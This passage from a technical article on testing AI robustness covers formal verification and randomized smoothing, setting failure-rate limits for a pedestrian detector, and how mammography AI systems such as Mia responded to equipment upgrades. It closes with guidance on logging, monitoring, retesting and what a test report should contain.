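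Verifiers can also contain bugs. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, compared with the winner's 123, but ten of its answers to other problems were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. It's unclear whether ACT made similar mistakes on the transformer problems, because the people who proposed them had removed cases where an attack found a counterexample. Anyone relying on a proof should check it with a second tool. Vibecheck, which came second, would have been a reasonable choice because it had no incorrect answers. Two researchers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

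Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds every result. Ladner and colleagues found that a counterexample very close to the decision boundary can appear or disappear depending on how results are rounded. Reducing the network's precision at deployment therefore calls for a new proof.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee for networks that are too large for formal verification. The tester makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and takes the network's most common classification as the output. This vote changes less abruptly than the network's individual answers, because a small change to the image only slightly changes the mixture of noisy copies.

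For Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σ*, suppose the winning answer has a probability of at least *p*, where *p* is above one half. The vote then can't change for any alteration of the image smaller than

*R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. An alteration of size *r* can reduce the winner's probability at most to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/*σ*), which reaches one half when *r* equals *R*.

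Suppose *σ* is 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the model answers "pedestrian" for 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies. With 99.9% confidence, the true probability of that answer is at least 98.65%, so *R* is about 0.55. If all 10,000 copies agree, the zero-failure bound gives a probability of at least 99.93%, and *R* rises to 0.80. If all of 100,000 copies agree, *R* rises only to 0.95.

These distances are smaller than they sound. *R* limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so if all of them change equally, an *R* of 0.55 allows each to change by only about a third of one brightness level.

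The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original network, so the product has to use the vote. At 30 images a second, 10,000 copies of each would require 300,000 evaluations a second. A product can use fewer copies in operation, but the vote will then have more errors unless the product gives no answer in close cases. The network usually also needs training on noisy images, which may reduce its accuracy on clear ones. The confidence level applies to each image separately, so up to about one in 1,000 certificates may be wrong.

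### What each guarantee covers

| Method | Inputs covered | Result | Main assumptions | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test with no failures | The whole domain of use | Upper bound on the failure probability | Independent runs, drawn as conditions occur in use | Any |
| Multilevel splitting | Random changes, usually to one input | Estimated failure probability | Correct distribution; samples reach every kind of failure | Any that can be run thousands or millions of times |
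| Formal verification | Every input in a stated set | Proof that none causes a failure | Correct verifier; matching arithmetic | Mostly small, with some large exceptions |
| Randomized smoothing | Every change to one input within a stated distance | The vote stays the same, with stated confidence | The product uses the vote | Any that can be run thousands of times |

A formal proof gives the strongest result, but only for the inputs it covers, which may be a tiny part of what the system receives. A test with no failures gives a weaker result about the whole domain.

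### Rotation, brightness and fog

Formal proofs can also cover realistic changes to an image, which partly answers the objection that small, unrelated changes to pixels have little to do with realistic conditions. A change in brightness, for example, adds the same number *b* to every pixel. In the small network above, *h*₁ depends on the difference between the pixels, so it stays at 0.2. If *b* lies between −0.1 and 0.1, *h*₂ lies between 0 and 0.4, and *y* between 0.15 and 0.55. The proof succeeds without dividing the range, because the pixels no longer vary separately.

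Smoothing can use random brightness shifts in the same way. Two shifts add up to another shift, so the formula for *R* gives a range of *b*, as long as no pixel reaches either limit of the scale.

Rotation is harder because each pixel of the rotated image depends on several original pixels and on the angle. A verifier can divide the angles into narrow slices, find the lowest and highest value of every pixel within each slice, and then proceed as before. If the slices are too wide, the pixel ranges include many images that no rotation could produce, and the proof fails.

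The range each proof covers may have to be very narrow, as the competition's MetaRoom problems show. In these problems, a camera in a room moves or turns slightly, and the network must still identify the object in front of it. The winner proved 93 of 100 cases and found counterexamples in six. But the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, or 0.00025 degrees. Covering 5 degrees in each direction with slices of that size would take 20,000 proofs per image. The counterexamples may also be unrealistic, because they can use any combination of pixel values within the intervals.

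Another group of problems in the competition attaches a generator, a network trained to slant handwritten digits, to the front of the classifier. The verifier checks every digit that the generator can produce within a given range. Six tools solved all 72 cases, 64 of them by proof. The proofs don't cover any way people slant their writing that the generator fails to imitate.

For fog, the objection is largely correct. Suppose a pedestrian 50 m away wears a dark coat with a brightness of 50 out of 255, and the fog's brightness is 200. By Koschmieder's law, the formula for fog given earlier, the coat's brightness rises to about 71 when visibility is 1 km and to about 167 when it is 100 m. A proof for changes of up to 2 levels covers neither case. If the distance to every object in the image were known, a verifier could use Koschmieder's law itself, with the fog's density as the only unknown,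 but the proof would then apply to the formula rather than to real fog.

A new camera is harder still, because it may change the colours, sharpness, noise and field of view at once, and no simple formula describes the difference. The manufacturer would learn more from driving with it and counting failures. A proof about small pixel changes is still useful for effects within its limits, such as rounding or faint sensor noise.

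The objection is much weaker for networks like those in ACAS Xu, whose five inputs describe the state of two aircraft, such as their positions and speeds. An engineer can specify a realistic range for each input, and the proof then covers every combination within those ranges, including ones nobody thought to test.

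## Setting limits, acting on a failed test and monitoring the system in use

A failure rate leads to a decision only when someone compares it with a limit. The standards do not set this limit, so a manufacturer has to work it out from how harmful an error is, how often each condition occurs and how well the existing alternative performs.

### Deriving a limit before the test

Suppose the detector in a company's current cars leads to 9 injuries per million pedestrians, and a new one must do no worse. Accident records suggest that one missed pedestrian in 10,000 is injured in normal light, when the driver usually brakes in time, and one in 1,000 in low light. Low light occurs on 10% of drives, so it affects 100,000 of every million pedestrians. If the company allows 4 injuries in normal light and 5 in low light, the highest acceptable miss rates *m* follow:

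Normal light: 900,000 × *m* / 10,000 = 4, so *m* ≈ 4.4%

Low light: 100,000 × *m* / 1,000 = 5, so *m* = 5%

The detector from the earlier table misses 4% of pedestrians in normal conditions, 6% in low light, 5% with blur and 17% with both. If blur occurs on 5% of drives, independently of the light, the detector misses 4.05% in normal light and 6.55% in low light. It passes the first limit and fails the second, with about 10.2 expected injuries per million. Its overall average of 4.3% would have passed, because the two limits average 4.5%. The average hides the failure because it counts a miss in low light the same as one in normal light.

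These limits depend on estimates that could be wrong. If one in 500 pedestrians missed in low light is injured, the limit for low light halves to 2.5%. The division into 4 and 5 injuries is also a choice, so the company should record who made it and why.

Another way to set a limit is to decide how much worse the system may be than the existing alternative. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, did this for a Google system that looks for cancer in mammograms (breast X-rays). In the UK, two people normally read each mammogram, and the screening service recalls the woman for more tests if they suspect cancer. The researchers decided in advance that the AI could be at most 5 percentage points worse than the first reader, both at finding cancers and at clearing healthy women.

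On 115,973 women's mammograms, the AI found 54.1% of cancers and the first reader found 43.7%. Both figures are low because they include cancers that doctors found up to 39 months later. The AI cleared 94.3% of women without cancer and the first reader cleared 95.2%, so the AI passed on both measures. But a 5-point margin would have allowed the AI to wrongly flag 9.8% of healthy women, about twice the first reader's 4.8%. It helps to convert a margin into numbers of people before agreeing to it.

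A measured rate is an estimate, so the limit should apply to its upper confidence bound. If the detector misses 4.3% of 1,000 independent pedestrians, the one-sided 95% bound is about 5.4%, which exceeds a 5% limit. At the same miss rate with 5,000 pedestrians, the bound is about 4.8%, which is within the limit.

### Limits on the average, each condition and the worst case

| Limit | Example | Detector's result | What it protects |
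|---|---|---|---|
| Average | At most 5% over all drives | 4.3%, passes | The total number of people, if all misses are equally harmful |
| Each condition | At most 5% normally, 8% with low light or blur, 10% with both | 4%, 6% and 5% pass; 17% fails | People who often meet a particular condition |
| Worst case | At most 10% at any level of light and blur in the stated range | At least 17%, fails | Anyone, however common the conditions turn out to be |

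The average comes from weighting each miss rate by its frequency:

0.855 × 4 + 0.095 × 6 + 0.045 × 5 + 0.005 × 17 = 4.3

A limit on this average gives almost no protection in low light combined with blur. Even if the detector missed every pedestrian in that condition, the average would rise only to 4.7% and stay within the limit.

Limits on each condition matter to people who encounter some conditions more often than average. Someone who walks home from a night shift is nearly always in low light and faces a miss rate of 6.55%. But these limits require enough test data in every condition, and each extra test is another chance for an acceptable system to fail by accident. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% chance of failing an acceptable system, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

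A worst-case limit can be set without knowing how common each condition is, which is useful when nobody has that information. But the tester has to search the whole range, including intermediate levels, and failure on one nearly impossible combination can rule out a useful system. For a product like the pedestrian detector, combining a limit on the average with limits on the most harmful conditions seems more sensible than any single limit.

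### Training on varied inputs

The obvious response to a failed test is to train the model on the condition that caused the failure, and this often works for that condition. For example, training on the artificial distortions described earlier greatly improved one image network's score on mosaics. The gain is much less certain to carry over to conditions the training left out.

Sadrieh tested this for wording by training four language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on tasks whose instructions had either one wording or several. The test used new tasks with new wordings and scored each answer by its overlap with a reference answer. Training on a random mixture of wordings raised the average score by 1.4 to 4.1 points compared with a single wording. Each extra wording tended to help less than the one before. However, the mixture did not reliably reduce the variation in a model's answers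 to the same question, so users could still get different answers by rephrasing it.

Consistency training aims to reduce that variation directly by penalising the model when its predictions differ between wordings. On the two Llama models, it produced the most consistent predictions for familiar tasks and wordings, but this advantage disappeared on new ones. It gave the best results of any method on the larger Llama model, but did worse than training on a single wording on both Qwen models.

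Sadrieh also found that different wordings of the same example often push a model's parameters in opposite directions during training. In the smallest Llama model, at least two wordings conflicted on 57% of parameters. Keeping only the changes that agreed with the majority roughly halved the variation in the two small models, but lowered accuracy in one of them. The two larger models showed no such advantage. Sadrieh attributes this to LoRA, a training method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. Only the larger models were trained with LoRA, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of model size.

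Greater consistency can also mean repeating the same mistake. Sadrieh checked six difficult questions by hand. For four of them, one of the more consistent models gave the same answer to every wording, and for one of those four the answer was wrong.

### Averaging over variants

A company can keep the model unchanged but run it on several variants of each input and use the most common answer. If a model answers a yes/no question correctly in 80% of wordings, a majority vote over five random wordings is correct 94% of the time. But if it answers correctly in only 40% of wordings, the vote is correct just 32% of the time. Voting makes answers more stable, but it improves accuracy only on questions the model already gets right in most wordings.

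Averaging also takes five times as much computation, and Sadrieh notes that the sensitivity returns as soon as the averaging stops. For images, averaging doesn't correct a fault that all the variants share, such as mud on the lens that shows in every slightly shifted copy of a photograph.

### Changing a setting

Controlled and uncontrolled factors can interact, so changing a setting may weaken an uncontrolled factor's effect, as lime did for the Ina tiles. Miller and Mak illustrate why these interactions matter with an invented function that has one setting and one uncontrolled factor. A search method that ignored the interaction did poorly at finding the best setting.

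Suppose engineers shorten the exposure time of the pedestrian detector's camera. The images blur less but contain more noise, and a crossed design gives these results:

| | Old exposure | New exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Normal light, sharp | 4% | 5% |
| Low light, sharp | 6% | 7% |
| Normal light, blurred | 5% | 6% |
| Low light, blurred | 17% | 10% |
| Average over all drives | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| Injuries per million pedestrians | 10.2 | 11.7 |

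The new exposure passes every limit on individual conditions but fails the limit on the average, while the old exposure does the reverse. By the earlier injury estimates, the new exposure is worse because it adds a few misses in common conditions to prevent many in a rare condition. Engineers who look only at the worst condition could therefore make the car more dangerous.

A decision threshold is often the easiest setting to change. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, studied 22,673 mammograms taken on three models of X-ray machine in a Swiss programme. A commercial AI system gave each mammogram a score from 0 to 100. In a simulation with a single threshold of 23 for all machines, the system flagged 23.5% of mammograms from the Siemens machines and 5.0% from the Philips ones.

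They then chose a separate threshold for each machine model: 37 for Siemens, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips. With these thresholds, the AI flagged 12.7% of mammograms instead of 18.6%, and found 101 of the 115 screen-detected cancers instead of 99. It found four more on the Philips machines but two fewer on the Siemens ones. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same mammograms that they used to evaluate them. After any remedy, a team should retest on data that it didn't use to choose the remedy.

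### Restricting use and handing over to a person

A new threshold can't help much if the scores separate the cases poorly. On the Philips machines, even with a threshold set for them, the AI found 77% of cancers, counting those that appeared within a year of screening, while the radiologists found 94%. There were only 35 cancers in total, so the AI's figure could plausibly be from 60% to 90%. Blum and colleagues suggest that some machines may have to be used without AI.

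Restricting the domain of use in this way is dependable, but it reduces coverage. The Philips machines produced a quarter of the mammograms in the study. For the pedestrian detector, excluding low light with blur would affect 0.5% of drives and reduce the worst listed miss rate from 17% to 6%. Excluding all low light would affect 10% of drives.

In a car, the restriction works only if the software recognises the excluded condition and the driver takes over. Suppose low light with blur occurs in 50 of 10,000 drives, and the software recognises it 90% of the time but gives a false alarm on 2% of the other drives. That produces 45 correct alarms and 199 false ones. Since 82% of alarms are false, drivers may learn to ignore them. The test should therefore cover both the software and the driver, including how quickly and how well drivers respond. AESIA recommends that a system shut down automatically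 if nobody responds to an alert within a safe time, but a moving car also has to reach a safe place to stop.

Handing cases over to people is easier where people already do the work. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, mammograms that the AI could not process would have gone to a second human reader, as they did before.

### A breast-screening system after a software upgrade

An upgrade to other equipment changed an AI system's performance in a Scottish breast screening service. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) tested Mia, a commercial system, on 55,916 screenings from NHS Grampian from April 2016 to March 2019 (*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*). All five X-ray machines were the same model, and the researchers knew of no differences between them.

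Mia gives each set of mammograms a score from 0 to 1, and its supplier, Kheiron, had preset a threshold of 0.1117. At that threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the service had recalled 5.0%. Yet Mia ranked the women well, with an AUC (the ranking measure described earlier) of 0.95. Reporting only the AUC would have hidden that the system was unusable at its preset threshold.

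The researchers gave Kheiron data from 16,204 screenings, and the company calculated a new threshold of 0.2938. When they plotted the monthly results for each machine, the researchers saw the recall rate jump on four of the five, at different times. They found from information stored with the images that each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% before the upgrades and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards.

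There is strong evidence that the upgrade caused the change. Nobody had altered Mia, and a change in the women attending would not have coincided with each machine's upgrade date. The first human reader's monthly recall rate showed no sign of a similar jump, ranging from 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrades and from 2.5% to 7.9% after them. The upgrade included several enhancements that may have affected the images, but the study did not identify which one was responsible.

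Kheiron then set one threshold for each software version, 0.2712 for the old and 0.4319 for the new. Few cancers had occurred since the upgrades, so the researchers had to supply 35 extra cases for the calculation. The results on the 45,444 screenings kept for testing were as follows.

| | Women recalled | Cancers found, of the 303 that screening had detected |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 48.3% | 298 |
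| Mia, a threshold for each software version | 13.0% | 277 |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 |

The new thresholds avoided about 16,000 recalls but missed 21 more cancers. Mia alone would still have recalled more than twice as many women as the first reader. The acceptable recall rate in the UK is below 9% for two readers with a third to settle disagreements. Mia would also have flagged 47 of 138 cancers that screening had missed and doctors found later. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues concluded that Mia would work best combined with human readers, which its supplier also recommends. They expect many screening centres to lack the data or expertise to adjust thresholds themselves.

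The same service later used a newer version of Mia on current patients. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service paused all changes to its X-ray machines during the study. Kheiron advised recalibrating first, but time and governance constraints prevented this, so the researchers used thresholds based on the older data. Mia flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier test. The researchers suggest that natural variation or a software change before the study began may explain the difference. People who reviewed the cases that only Mia had flagged found 11 additional cancers among 10,889 women. Mia was therefore useful while the service kept its machines unchanged, but a hospital can't postpone upgrades forever.

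### What to log

The Scottish researchers could identify the cause because the images recorded the software version. A log should contain the version of every component that can affect the input, as well as the version of the model. It should also include:

- the model's score, so that engineers can work out what another threshold would have done;
- the measured conditions, such as light level or image quality;
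- the final decision, and whether a person overruled the model;
- the correct answer, when it becomes known;
- inputs that the model rejected or never received.

The last item is easy to forget. In the later Scottish study, an old coding error ended computer sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity, and the images of 4,992 women (29% of those eligible) never reached Mia. Nobody could have detected this from statistics on the images Mia did read. AESIA also recommends recording the cause of each fault, the type of correction, whether the correction is permanent and how well it worked.

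### Detecting a change

Correct answers often arrive too late for monitoring, since some of the cancers that a screening system misses only appear years later. The recall rate, which is the share of women the system flags, is available immediately and can reveal a large change. If Mia normally flags 10% of women, it should flag about 20 out of 200 and only very rarely more than 33. After an upgrade that raised the rate to 30%, it would flag about 60. An alarm on the recall rate needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, because a sudden fall may mean the system is missing cancers.

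Each machine needs its own chart. If the rate on one of five equally busy machines rises from 10% to 30% while the others stay at 10%, the overall rate rises only to 14%, which could be mistaken for normal monthly variation.

A stable recall rate doesn't prove that the system still finds cancers. Kelly and colleagues estimate that it takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, to measure the share of cancers found to within 5 percentage points. A small service may need a year or more to collect that many.

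They also ran Google's system in the background at two London services, without affecting patients' care. Follow-up results were not yet available, so they aimed to keep the system's recall rate within 2 percentage points of the first reader's. After about two weeks, the AI was flagging 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first readers. A new threshold lowered the AI's rates to 6.7% and 10.0%, while the first readers' rate was 4.7% at both services, so only the first service met the target.

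One likely cause was that the original thresholds were based on data about eight years old. In those data, the AI had recalled 10.9% of women examined on a newer machine, the Selenia Dimensions, and 6.3% of those examined on its predecessor. The Scottish service also used the Selenia Dimensions, so there were problems with two AI systems from different companies on this machine.

Rates at the London services varied greatly from week to week, which made gradual changes hard to detect. Comparing the AI with a person who reads the same images helps, because a change in the patients usually affects both.

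### When to retest

ISO/IEC's draft ties the frequency of retesting to risk but gives no intervals. A company can estimate how much harm a fault would do before the next test. Suppose a fleet of cars passes a million pedestrians a day, and a faulty update raises injuries from 9 to 20 per million. About 330 extra injuries could occur between monthly tests, or about 77 between weekly ones. The company should test every update to such a system before release instead of relying on a fixed schedule.

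Several other events should also trigger a retest:

- a new decision threshold, prompt, number format or set of training data;
- a change to equipment or software that supplies the input, even if its maker calls the change minor;
- a new site, language or group of users;
- conditions outside the tested range, or much more common than the test assumed;
- an alarm from the monitoring, or a serious error.

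The quickest retest uses a fixed set of inputs. A company that rents access to a language model can send it the same few hundred questions every day and compare any change in the answers with the noise floor. For X-ray machines, de Vries, Lip and colleagues suggest using realistic artificial breasts, called phantoms. Technicians can scan one just before and just after an upgrade, without waiting to examine patients. If the AI's score changes by more than its usual variation, the equipment is probably the cause. A fixed set can't reveal changes in the users or patients, so the other monitoring is still necessary.

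New versions can still fail in ways these checks miss, so AESIA recommends releasing a new version to a small group first. A hospital could do the same with equipment upgrades, upgrading one machine first and comparing it with the others.

### What a reviewer should find in the test report

1. The exact version of the system, including its threshold, prompts and number format, and the equipment that supplied the input.
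2. The domain of use, and a table of uncontrolled factors with their ranges, frequencies and sources. The report should name any factor that the team did not test and explain why.
3. The limits, with the date, the person responsible and the calculation from harm, frequency and the existing alternative.
4. The method of producing each perturbation, with evidence that it resembles the real condition and that the correct answer is still known.
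5. The combinations tested, the number of independent items in each and the number of repeated runs.
6. The results for each condition as well as the average, including performance under normal conditions, confidence intervals and the noise floor. For individual decisions, the report should also give the number that changed in each direction.
7. The factors and interactions that caused the variation, with the frequencies and correlations that the analysis assumed.
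8. Every failed test, including those from earlier versions, and the remedy for each. The retest should use new data and report any loss of accuracy under normal conditions.
9. If a person is supposed to take over, the share of dangerous conditions that the system recognises, its false alarms and the person's own performance.
10. The monitoring plan, with alarm limits, retest dates, trigger events and the name of someone who has the authority to switch the system off.
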